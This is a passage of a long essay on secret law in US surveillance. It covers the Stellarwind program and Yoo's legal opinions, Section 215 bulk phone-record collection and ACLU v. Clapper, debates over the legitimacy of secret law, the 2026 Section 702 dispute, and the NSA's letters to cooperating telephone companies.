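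Congress was willing to change FISA, which Hayden thought, perhaps rightly, was too slow for the emergency. In the days after September 11, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct this kind of surveillance without a court order. The NSA's general counsel asked Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, whether the idea had merit. The inspectors found no record of a reply. In late October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, so it had time to consider the question.

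### An approval that expired every 45 days

Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, according to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). For each renewal, CIA analysts wrote a memorandum on the current terrorist threat, though at the beginning they did not know what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, recommending that the president authorize the surveillance. The CIA director and the secretary of defense signed the memorandum.

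It then went to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The office advised the attorney general whether the threat was still serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable. The attorney general certified the authorization "as to form and legality", and Bush signed it. He signed 43 such authorizations between October 2001 and December 2006.

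Frequent renewal is a sensible safeguard if somebody really asks whether a program should continue. But everyone in this process worked for the president, and the memoranda didn't routinely cover whether the surveillance had helped against earlier threats. They mostly described how dangerous al-Qaeda still was, and officials who worked on the later versions called them "scary memos". When a draft didn't make a compelling case, a CIA lawyer would ask the analysts for more information about threats, and no CIA director ever refused to sign.

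No law required the attorney general's certificate, but Justice Department officials told the inspectors that it gave the program a sense of legitimacy. Gonzales said it would reassure the NSA and the staff of cooperating companies. He also thought it would be useful for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program.

Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the certificate the day he learned of the program, before anyone had written a legal opinion on it. His signature still reassured Hayden, who mistakenly took it to mean that the Justice Department had reviewed the program, and that belief helped get the program running.

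### Yoo's opinion of November 2001

John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, supplied the opinion four weeks later, on 2 November. In *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists* (Yoo, 2001), he acknowledged that Bush had already approved the surveillance. He also wrote that, because of secrecy and time pressure, the opinion had not gone through his office's usual editing and review.

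He began with Executive Order 12333, the published order that restricts what intelligence agencies may do. He argued that the surveillance complied with it, and that even if it didn't, a president can depart from his own order without rescinding it or telling anyone. He cited an opinion Charles Cooper had written in December 1986 to defend the arms sales to Iran. On this view, a citizen who read a published order couldn't know whether it still applied. The public notice of waivers that Kitrosser proposed would solve this problem.

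FISA was harder to deal with, because a president can't waive a statute. Yoo admitted that the authorization was "in tension with FISA", but argued that FISA was only a "safe harbor". He meant that surveillance under a FISA order is certainly lawful, but surveillance without one may be lawful too. Similarly, under some tax rules, a taxpayer who follows a particular formula is safe from penalties, but one who uses another method hasn't necessarily broken the law.

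His argument had three steps:

1. Reading FISA to restrict the president's power to protect the country would raise serious constitutional doubts.
2. Lawyers should avoid such a reading unless Congress has clearly stated that it wanted to restrict him.
3. Congress had made no such statement.

The second step adapts a principle that courts often use, but the third is very weak. Yoo himself wrote that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" of surveillance for foreign intelligence. He also left out the rule that lets the president conduct surveillance without court orders for 15 days after a declaration of war. Congress would have had no reason to write that rule unless it expected presidents to need court orders after those 15 days, even in wartime.

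Yoo left out the steel seizure case too. If FISA did restrict the president, the surveillance fell into Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. Yoo argued that Congress could not limit the president's power to gather intelligence against direct attack, but he did not mention that, under the leading precedent, such claims deserve great suspicion.

The rest of the opinion dealt with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Yoo compared intercepting international calls to searching travelers at the border, and cited cases that allowed drug tests and sobriety checkpoints without warrants. He also reported the president's view that asking for court orders would endanger secrecy. Yoo thought a court would probably not grant orders for some parts of the program, which could equally have been a reason to doubt that those parts were legal.

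Yoo's haste is understandable, since he was working seven weeks after the attacks, while somebody was mailing anthrax to government offices. But haste doesn't explain why he repeated the same basic analysis in October 2002, after he'd had a year to check it.

### The people who could not check it

Until Yoo left in May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew about Stellarwind: Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, who handled applications to the surveillance court. Baker found out only after he noticed "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to a secret program. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, never knew. Neither did Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general at the time, although Ashcroft asked the White House for permission to tell him. Bush himself decided which lawyers and other non-operational officials could know.

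The White House told only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel about Stellarwind, John Yoo, who believed in very broad presidential power. Bybee said Yoo had become "the White House's guy" on national security. This counts against Pozen's expectation that Justice Department lawyers would resist an illegal plot.

The NSA's own lawyers could not get access to Yoo's opinions, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009). Bush would not let the NSA's inspector general learn of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began.

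The surveillance court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of Stellarwind in January 2002. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, learned of it that May and asked about the president's powers. Yoo (2002) answered in a letter that largely repeated his legal opinion. She could read the letter at the White House but could not keep it. The judges tried to prevent warrant applications from including information from Stellarwind without their knowledge, but nobody had brought them a case about whether the program itself was lawful.

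Hayden briefed the leaders of both congressional intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, three weeks after the program began. He and his successor had held 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings suggested stopping the program.

After a briefing on the program in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because security restrictions prevented him from consulting his staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record, and released it after the press revealed the program in 2005.

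Hayden could be right that nobody asked him to stop, but Rockefeller's letter shows that this is weak evidence of approval. A senator who can't find out whether a program is legal may reasonably hesitate to demand that the NSA end it while the CIA is warning of attacks. Until the program became public, the only sign of Rockefeller's doubts was that letter, which most of Congress didn't know about.

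### The crisis of March 2004

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and soon noticed that the opinions did not address the 15-day rule. That August he told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems but the conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep certifying. Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October. Addington told Philbin that he would have to justify telling even Goldsmith about the program.

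Goldsmith agreed with Philbin, and in December the two took their doubts to Addington and Gonzales. The White House said it would "pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. But Addington and Gonzales resisted Goldsmith's request for help from James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, and agreed only in late January 2004. Comey was particularly troubled that Yoo's analysis meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully notifying Congress.

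On 4 March, a week before the current authorization expired, Ashcroft agreed with Comey that the program had legal problems. Hours later Ashcroft went into the hospital, seriously ill, and Comey became acting attorney general. Gonzales then asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions at least covered the program. The lawyers reread the opinions and concluded that they could not send the letter, because Yoo had not accurately described everything the NSA was doing. Part of Stellarwind had apparently run for more than two years without a legal opinion that covered it.

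Cheney suggested on 9 March that Bush might have to renew the program without the Justice Department's approval. The next afternoon he and other officials met the Gang of Eight. Gonzales recalled a consensus that the program should continue, but he had an obvious interest in remembering agreement, and nobody had invited the Justice Department to explain its objections.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the new authorization. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, told Gonzales and Card that he objected to the program. According to Goldsmith's notes, he complained that the NSA was collecting more than the authorizations and legal opinions allowed. He then said that his view didn't matter, because Comey was the attorney general.

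Bush signed the renewal the next morning anyway. Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general and told Goldsmith that the president had interpreted the law for himself.

Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, all considered resigning. Mueller drafted a letter that withdrew the FBI from the program and said he would resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush in private. Comey said the president's staff had known about the department's concerns for weeks, but he got the impression that Bush had not fully heard about them. If that impression was right, the people who controlled access to the program had kept its most important problem from Bush while he was approving it.

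Bush told Mueller to work with Comey to resolve the legal concerns. On 19 March Bush signed changes that limited the program to al-Qaeda and its affiliates. The NSA soon stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk until the surveillance court approved the practice in July.

The lawyers therefore won real changes, but only because their advice came with the risk that several senior officials would resign together in an election year. In the days between the renewal and the changes, Comey let the department keep cooperating because Goldsmith advised him that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including the attorney general. If Goldsmith was right, a president can overrule the lawyers who are supposed to tell him what the law allows.

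### The government's defense

Goldsmith completed a new opinion on 6 May 2004. It relied mainly on the resolution Congress had passed after September 11, which authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. Goldsmith argued that armies have always intercepted enemy communications, so Congress had approved intercepting al-Qaeda's, and that this approval exempted the surveillance from FISA. He thought that if the point was unclear, lawyers should choose the reading that avoided a constitutional conflict.

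This is a better argument than Yoo's, because it depends on something Congress did. If it is right, the surveillance moves from Jackson's weakest category to his strongest. It is also fairly convincing when applied to surveillance of a phone call between an al-Qaeda commander and his fighters in Afghanistan.

The argument is much less convincing for calls to and from people in the United States over several years. The resolution doesn't mention surveillance, while FISA covers it in detail and allows the president only 15 days of it without court orders, even after a formal declaration of war. A defender could reply that the 15 days were meant to give Congress time to pass wartime rules, and that the resolution did this. But members who were openly discussing a change to FISA in the same month as the resolution can hardly have thought they had already made one. The resolution also probably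 falls short of the plain authorization the Supreme Court looked for in Endo's case.

The government's other defense was that the Constitution gives the president inherent power to gather intelligence against an enemy, regardless of what laws Congress passes. In January 2009, days before Bush left office, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009) disavowed several propositions from its 2001–2003 opinions. One was Yoo's claim, repeated in a 2002 memorandum, that FISA contains no clear statement restricting the president. The office said this claim was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

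The New York Times revealed part of Stellarwind in December 2005. A month later, the Justice Department published much of Goldsmith's reasoning in a white paper. Lawyers and members of Congress could then debate whether the 2001 resolution overrode FISA without learning whose phones the NSA was tapping. Publishing the argument earlier would probably have given al-Qaeda little warning, though the government might disagree. Terrorists already knew that the United States tapped phones, and whether a judge had signed an order probably mattered little to them.

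Yoo's opinion stayed secret much longer. In July 2009 the National Security Archive was still seeking the opinions through a lawsuit, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). The department released Yoo (2001) in March 2011 with almost everything blacked out, so emptywheel's *Newly Released OLC Opinion Reveals How Yoo Relied on Eliminating Fourth Amendment* (2011) reconstructed the argument from snippets. A fuller version appeared only in May 2018.

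Congress changed FISA in 2007 and 2008, giving the NSA broader powers to collect foreigners' communications than it had under Stellarwind. The new laws provided a public basis for later surveillance of that kind, but they are poor evidence that Congress ratified the original program. Bush had publicly confirmed only the interception of content, and the bulk collection of metadata was still secret. Gonzales, by then attorney general, had testified that the 2004 dispute concerned other intelligence activities. The inspectors general didn't think he meant to mislead Congress, but they called his testimony "confusing, inaccurate" and misleading in effect. Congress had ordered their investigation in the 2008 law, which suggests that members did not think they knew enough about the program.

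### What the inspectors general found

The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal assessment. He found that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed. He also concluded that the White House's strict limits on access made it harder for the department to give the president the best available advice. The inspectors could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers because he, like Yoo and Addington, declined to be interviewed.

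The findings about how the NSA ran the program were more favorable. Its inspector general found mistakes, such as mistyped phone numbers, but no intentional misuse. Hayden had told his staff to do what the president had authorized and "not one photon or electron more".

It was unclear whether Stellarwind had worked. In 2006 the FBI studied a sample of the leads it had received from the program since October 2001. The FBI counted a lead as significant if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant, and only 1.2 percent met that standard. A second study, covering leads from August 2004 to January 2006, found no significant leads.

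Mueller said that he would not dismiss a program because of its "percentage of hits" and that one important lead could justify many useless ones. Hayden claimed that Stellarwind would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers. But when the inspectors asked for examples of success, people at different agencies kept citing the same few cases. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work against terrorism. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency hadn't tracked how it used the information.

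Secrecy also made the program less useful. At the CIA, the people who knew about it included too many senior managers and too few analysts who could use it. FBI agents complained that the leads included too little information about why someone was under suspicion. These findings make it harder to defend Stellarwind by its results, though they don't rule out that it prevented an attack nobody knows about.

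### The opinion on boat strikes

The Office of Legal Counsel is still writing secret opinions about the use of force. In July 2025 it wrote a classified opinion defending military strikes on boats that the Trump administration accuses of carrying drugs, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'*. In MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes*, a White House official said that every strike took place in international waters and complied with the law of armed conflict. Outside lawyers doubt that the United States can be in an armed conflict with drug smugglers, but they can't read the opinion's reasoning.

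The opinion was still unpublished as of 30 September 2026, though ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported that a court might order its release. By then the military had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

That day Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in a lawsuit by civil liberties groups that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "working law". The government can often withhold advice that officials are still considering, but it has a harder time withholding the rules an agency follows. Engelmayer noted that officials had repeatedly cited the opinion in public to defend the strikes. He did not order its release, because it might be protected as confidential advice to the president. According to the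 ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement by one of the groups suing, he gave the government until 14 October to let him read it.

The government argues that releasing the opinion would expose intelligence sources. That may be true of some passages, but the same office has shown that it can remove them. On 13 January 2026, ten days after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Justice Department published an unclassified version of its opinion on the raid. Readers could then judge for themselves its main argument, that the operation was too limited to count as a war requiring Congress's approval (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026, *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law*).

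The groups suing over the boat strikes say the secret opinion reportedly also claims to protect the people who ordered or carried out the strikes from prosecution. If it does, a future prosecutor might drop the case based on reasoning that the families of the dead can't yet read.

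## Bulk telephone records and a secret reading of the law

The government's case for the boat strikes rests on an opinion by the executive's own lawyers. Stellarwind's bulk collection of telephone records also rested on such an opinion until May 2006, when judges began approving it under a public statute, Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Committees of Congress heard about the collection, and Congress renewed the statute in 2010 and 2011. The program therefore had much wider approval than it had under Stellarwind, but the public didn't know that officials read Section 215 as covering records of nearly every phone call in the country.

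That reading was secret law, a legal rule or binding interpretation that governs official conduct but that the government keeps from the public. Anyone could look up Section 215, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant to an authorized investigation" of terrorism. A reader would probably have imagined an agent asking a hotel for a suspect's bill.

### From hotel bills to every phone call

When the provision began in 1998, it let the FBI ask the surveillance court for records from only four kinds of business, including hotels and car rental companies, and only if the FBI had specific facts suggesting that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. In 2001 the Patriot Act extended the provision to any "tangible things" held by anyone and dropped the requirement for specific facts about the customer. In March 2006 Congress added a requirement that the records be relevant to an investigation.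 While members debated that change, government lawyers were secretly planning to use the same section to collect phone records in bulk.

The lawyers needed a new legal basis because the phone companies had become nervous, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Newspapers had exposed part of Stellarwind, and reporters were looking into the phone records. A court order would make it safer for the companies to hand over the records.

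The lawyers already had a model from July 2004, when Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata under another part of FISA. She accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would bear directly on terrorism, but thought the NSA needed to collect on a large scale to find that part. She also deferred to the senior officials who said large-scale collection was necessary.

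On 23 May 2006 the government asked the court to apply the same reasoning to telephones. Its argument went roughly as follows:

1. Information is relevant to an investigation if it "bears upon, or is pertinent to" it, a definition that emptywheel quotes from the government's memorandum.
2. Terrorists' calls are somewhere among the billions of calls that Americans make, but investigators don't know where.
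3. The NSA can find them by tracing which numbers have been in contact, but only if it already has the records in bulk.
4. All the records are therefore relevant, including those with no connection to terrorism.

The last step is the weak one. By the same reasoning, a detective looking for a fraudster could demand every customer's statements from every bank, because the fraudster's account must be among them and the detective's software needs all the statements.

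The memorandum also did not address several legal problems. Under Section 215, the FBI receives the records, but these would go to the NSA. The government wanted new records every day as the companies created them, which the section didn't provide for. Another statute forbids phone companies to give customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order isn't one of them. The government didn't raise that problem with the court until late 2008.

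Judge Malcolm Howard signed the ten-page order the next day. It dealt mostly with how the NSA should handle the records, and he wrote no opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the collection. Judges renewed the order about every 90 days, dozens of times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Claire Eagan was the first judge of the surveillance court to explain the legal reasoning, on 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after the program became public. She largely accepted the government's 2006 argument that the terrorist communications were somewhere in the data and the NSA could find them only after gathering all of it. She therefore found that "the whole production is relevant to the ongoing investigation out of necessity" (quoted in emptywheel, 2013). In *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order*, Eagan (2013) also held that the Fourth Amendment didn't bar the collection,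 because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that it doesn't protect the numbers people dial. She also thought that Congress had accepted this reading of Section 215 when it renewed the section.

### What the surveillance court could check

The court did supervise the program. It let analysts search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated NSA system was comparing incoming records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met that standard. The NSA said it had thought the rule applied only to records it had already archived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", and for six months analysts needed the court's approval for each number they searched.

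Nobody outside the executive had that kind of control over Stellarwind. But the violations had gone on for more than two years before the court heard of them, and Walton acknowledged that he had to rely heavily on the government to monitor itself. He let the collection continue, partly because officials kept telling him it was vital to national security.

The judges also heard only from the government's lawyers. Former members of the court told the Board that they were comfortable with this when considering a warrant for one suspect, but that opposing arguments would have helped them greatly when the government proposed a new program. An opposing lawyer in 2006 would probably have pointed to the statute on customers' phone records.

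### What members of Congress could read

The intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress received the 2006 order and the government's application, and officials briefed them. Other members could read neither document. In December 2009, before the first renewal, the executive branch sent the intelligence committees a five-page paper on the program and encouraged them to show it to every member. Members could read it in a secure room for a limited time. They couldn't copy it or take their notes away, and their personal staff weren't eligible for the security clearance needed to help.

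This was still far more than ordinary members got in 1944, when Congress funded the atomic bomb. The version of the paper written for the second renewal said plainly that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls that certain companies handled, including calls within the United States. But it contained no legal analysis, so a member who read it would have learned what the NSA was doing but not why anyone thought Section 215 allowed it. It mentioned compliance problems but left out Walton's finding that the NSA's systems were "never adequately designed" to follow the court's rules. It also didn't explain that one search could give an analyst the calling records of thousands of people.

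In 2011 the Senate committee offered the new paper to all senators, but the House committee didn't share it with members outside the committee. Dozens of representatives had joined the House that January, after the earlier paper circulated, so most of them had no chance to read either one before they voted. Members could ask officials for briefings, but those who had never heard of the program would have had trouble knowing what to ask.

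### Wyden's warnings and the Snowden leak

Senator Wyden knew about the program as a member of the intelligence committee. During the May 2011 renewal debate, he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, so his listeners had to decide whether to trust him. Congress extended Section 215 for four more years.

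At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA was gathering any kind of data about millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No sir, not wittingly," as Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts. Wyden knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules stopped him from correcting it. Although the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in debate, the Senate itself could have punished him. Clapper's answer gave a false reassurance to anyone who had wondered about Wyden's earlier warnings.

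Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order for phone records, which The Guardian published on 5 June 2013. Representative James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said the government's interpretation of the act made "a mockery of the legal standard". He sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had received the original order, so he had less excuse for his surprise than members outside the committees.

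Officials believed a public debate would have alerted terrorists to the program, so they told a court and congressional leaders instead, which they considered a reasonable compromise. That concern may explain why they hid the program in 2006, but the government kept it running for more than two years after the leak and asked the court to renew it. The government evidently thought the program was still worth having after it became public.

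### Whether renewal ratified the program

Courts usually presume that Congress knows how judges and agencies have interpreted a statute, and that it adopts their interpretation if it reenacts the statute unchanged. For example, if courts have held for years that a tax on "vehicles" applies to bicycles, and Congress reenacts the tax in the same words, courts would usually presume that Congress meant to keep taxing bicycles. The government argued that Congress adopted the surveillance court's reading of Section 215 when it reauthorized the section in 2010 and 2011. Eagan and a federal district judge in New York agreed.

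The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the program days after the leak. The leaked order was addressed to a Verizon company, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had collected its records. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* had lost a few months earlier because they had no such proof.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 didn't authorize the program. The judges pointed out that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, but the government was in effect treating all its counterterrorism work as one enormous investigation. Congress had also excluded "threat assessments", in which agents look for possible dangers without specific facts to go on. Storing everyone's records in case they became useful was even further from an investigation than a threat assessment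 was.

The government compared its orders to broad subpoenas that courts had upheld. In one case, prosecutors had obtained more than two years of records of large money orders from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City. The judges replied that even that demand covered one business and a fixed period. They saw no natural limit to the government's theory, which would also have allowed it to collect everyone's medical and financial records.

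The judges then rejected the argument from renewal. They wrote that reenacting a statute can't change its plain meaning, and that Congress can't have ratified a program unknown to the public and to many of its own members. The government's best reply was that courts don't normally count how many legislators knew of an interpretation. The judges accepted this for ordinary cases, in which anyone who dislikes an interpretation can read it and complain to Congress. In those cases, members may be unaware of an interpretation only because nobody objects to it. When the interpretation is secret, Congress's silence isn't evidence that nobody objects, and the judges wrote that inferring approval from it "would ignore reality".

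The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. It added that Congress had no judicial interpretation to adopt in 2010 and 2011, because no judge had yet written an opinion explaining how Section 215 allowed the program. Most members could have read only a description of the program.

Once the leak had made the program public, Congress might have ratified it by renewing Section 215 unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, but the court's ruling made the meaning of such a vote less clear. After Congress changed the law that June, a court filing described by emptywheel (2015) included the argument that Congress had ratified the Second Circuit's interpretation, because it knew of the ruling and left the relevant words alone. Both sides could therefore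 cite unchanged wording as approval, which is a good reason to prefer an explicit vote.

### What Congress chose once it knew

By then Congress also had a public assessment of whether the program worked. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The program had sometimes provided extra leads about known suspects, or helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board saw no evidence of bad faith, but it concluded that the program was unlawful and should end. Two of the five members did not concur, according to a later Board report.

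These findings don't rule out that the records could have stopped an attack. But officials had repeatedly told the surveillance court that the program was vital, and until 2013 nobody outside a small group could question that claim.

The Second Circuit did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was already debating the matter. Judge Robert Sack wrote in a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could in effect overrule the decision, since it interpreted a statute and not the Constitution. Congress instead passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection after a 180-day transition. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a suspect's number. Congress also gave the surveillance court a way to hear outside lawyers on important questions and required the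 government to review the court's significant opinions for release.

The ACLU asked the Second Circuit to stop the collection during the transition as well. In its second decision, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the court refused because Congress had meant the program to continue until the new system was ready. So the program ran for its last six months with the open approval of Congress, which it had lacked for nine years.

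### The case against secret law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who keeps his rules secret has failed to make law properly. Fuller knew that most people never read most laws, but some do, and others follow their example. Publication also lets people criticize a law, and without it nobody can check whether officials are following it.

Fuller's point about checking officials applies especially well to rules that only officials follow, because nobody else is in a position to notice when officials break them. The secret reading of Section 215 was such a rule, since it set out what the NSA could collect and required nothing of ordinary phone users. A defender of secret law could reply that Fuller was mainly worried about people who must obey rules they can't read, and the secret reading was less cruel than a secret criminal law.

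Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016) that secrecy also tends to make the law worse. This seems plausible, since Yoo's opinions left out the steel seizure case and the 2006 memorandum left out the statute on phone records. Critics would have found either omission within days of publication.

In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2016), the law professor Dakota Rudesill distinguishes secret law from secret facts, such as the name of an NSA target, and thinks the case against secret law is stronger. As a middle course between accepting secret law and abolishing it, he proposes that public law should always prevail over secret law, that there should be no secret crimes, and that the government should announce when it has made secret law and set dates for it to expire and be published. If the government had followed these rules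 in 2006, it would have had to announce that the court had adopted an important new interpretation. Members who heard Wyden's warning would then have known that it referred to something real.

### The case for laws that must stay private

In *Logically Private Laws*, MacIntosh (2018) argues the opposite, that a good law may sometimes have to be secret. He calls a law logically private if it would lose its existence, legitimacy, goodness and effectiveness once people knew about it. Voters would repeal it, and the people it was meant to control would find ways around it. He imagines two countries whose populations hate each other because of past conflicts. Their leaders sign a secret treaty while still sounding hostile in public, and both populations enjoy a peace they would have rejected.

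MacIntosh answers the objection that only a lawful authority can make law by arguing that elected representatives can follow the proper procedures, keep quiet about the result, and watch for abuse. Another objection is that law must express the public will. He replies that voters can misjudge what they really want. As an example, he says Canada's party leaders have long had a little-known pact to keep capital punishment from coming to a vote, because a horrible crime might inflame the public.

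The treaty is an appealing example because MacIntosh stipulates that the peace is good for everyone. In real cases, the officials who want the secret law have to judge for themselves whether it is good for everyone. It is also hard to say that voters have authorized a law that survives only because they can't find out about it and repeal it. MacIntosh can reply that voters authorized the institutions that made it. But Mokrosinska, who makes a similar argument from authorized procedures, excludes secrets whose existence officials hide.

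Bulk collection is a harder case for critics than unmarked police cars. A law openly allowing the NSA to collect everyone's phone records reveals the method along with the rule, and a careful terrorist might stop using phones. But the program also shows how officials could misapply MacIntosh's idea. Those who ran it believed it was vital, and Congress ended it once voters knew, which fits his definition. Yet it did so little good that it probably wasn't a good law by his own standard, and the people who could have pointed this out couldn't examine it while it was secret.

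### The dispute over Section 702

Congress now faces a similar problem with Section 702, which it added to FISA in 2008. The section lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages. In an April press release, Wyden (2026) said that a secret interpretation of Section 702 affects Americans' privacy. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had covered the matter in a classified annex in 2023 but left it out of its new report. By then the Board had only one member, because President Trump had fired its three Democrats, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

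Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses*, reports that Wyden has again warned that Americans would be "stunned" by how officials have used the law. Wyden was right about Section 215, which is a reason to take him seriously, but citizens can't object to an interpretation without knowing what it is.

Press reports summarized in the International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* give somewhat more detail about a ruling that the surveillance court issued on 17 March 2026. Analysts had been using filters to narrow results to one American's messages, without the approval and records that the law requires for a search. The court reportedly held that this filtering is a search. It ordered changes to the filters but allowed the surveillance to continue for another year.

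The ruling affects how much anyone can infer from the government's published figures. The FBI says that about 99 percent of its searches for Americans' messages follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical account, points out that if analysts didn't record their use of filters as searches, auditors would not have reviewed or counted it. The Justice Department told the court about one such FBI filter in February 2025, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes the department approved.

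The law gave the government until 13 September 2026 to declassify the March ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. It had done neither by 27 October. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling to help get Section 702 renewed. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had joined its senior Democrat in asking for publication by mid-May. But when Wyden offered in April to support a short extension in exchange for declassification, Cotton objected, according to *Wyden to Force Declassification of Secret Court Opinion on FISA "Serious Abuses"* (2026), a statement by Demand Progress, which campaigns for surveillance reform.

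The House rejected a short extension of Section 702 in June, and the law lapsed the next day. The surveillance has continued because the court's March order lasts until March 2027. Members are in a better position than in 2011 because they know that the ruling exists and roughly what it says, and they can refuse to renew the law until the government releases the ruling. If they renew the law before then, their vote will show that they want the surveillance to continue, but not that they accept the government's view of what counts as a search.

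## What secret approval gives a private company in law

The NSA depended on telephone companies for Stellarwind and the bulk collection of phone records because the companies owned the cables and switches that carried the calls. When customers found out and sued, judges and members of Congress had to decide what a company gains by helping at a president's request.

### The letters to the telephone companies

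Soon after the September 11 attacks, two phone companies contacted the NSA and asked how they could help. The NSA's inspector general described what followed in an unfinished report dated March 2009, which became public through the press in June 2013 (ACLU, *Draft NSA IG Report*, 2013). He identified the companies only by letters of the alphabet.

On 8 October 2001, four days after President Bush first authorized Stellarwind, the NSA told its staff to seek the cooperation of Companies A, B and C. They made it clear that taking part was voluntary, and all three companies agreed within days. Together these companies gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of the international calls into and out of the United States. They began collecting as soon as they heard that formal letters were on the way. (The inspector general also dated the first calls they passed on to 6 and 7 October, so at least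 one of his dates is probably wrong.)

Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, wrote to the three companies on 16 October to ask for international communications and call records. He told them the president had authorized this with the attorney general's legal concurrence. The NSA sent new letters whenever Bush renewed the program, and by December 2006 it had prepared 147 letters for five companies. Company D's letters stayed at the NSA because nobody at the company had the clearance to store them.

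The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read the correspondence in 2007. In its report, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), the committee wrote that every letter cited the president's authorization and that all but one cited the attorney general's judgment that the activities were lawful. The remaining letter, which covered less than sixty days, cited the judgment of the counsel to the president instead.

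That letter dates from March 2004, when Bush renewed the program without the Justice Department's approval. On 12 March the NSA told the companies that Gonzales, the president's counsel, had approved the authorization for form and legality. Neither the inspector general nor the committee says that anyone told the companies why the approval no longer came from the attorney general.

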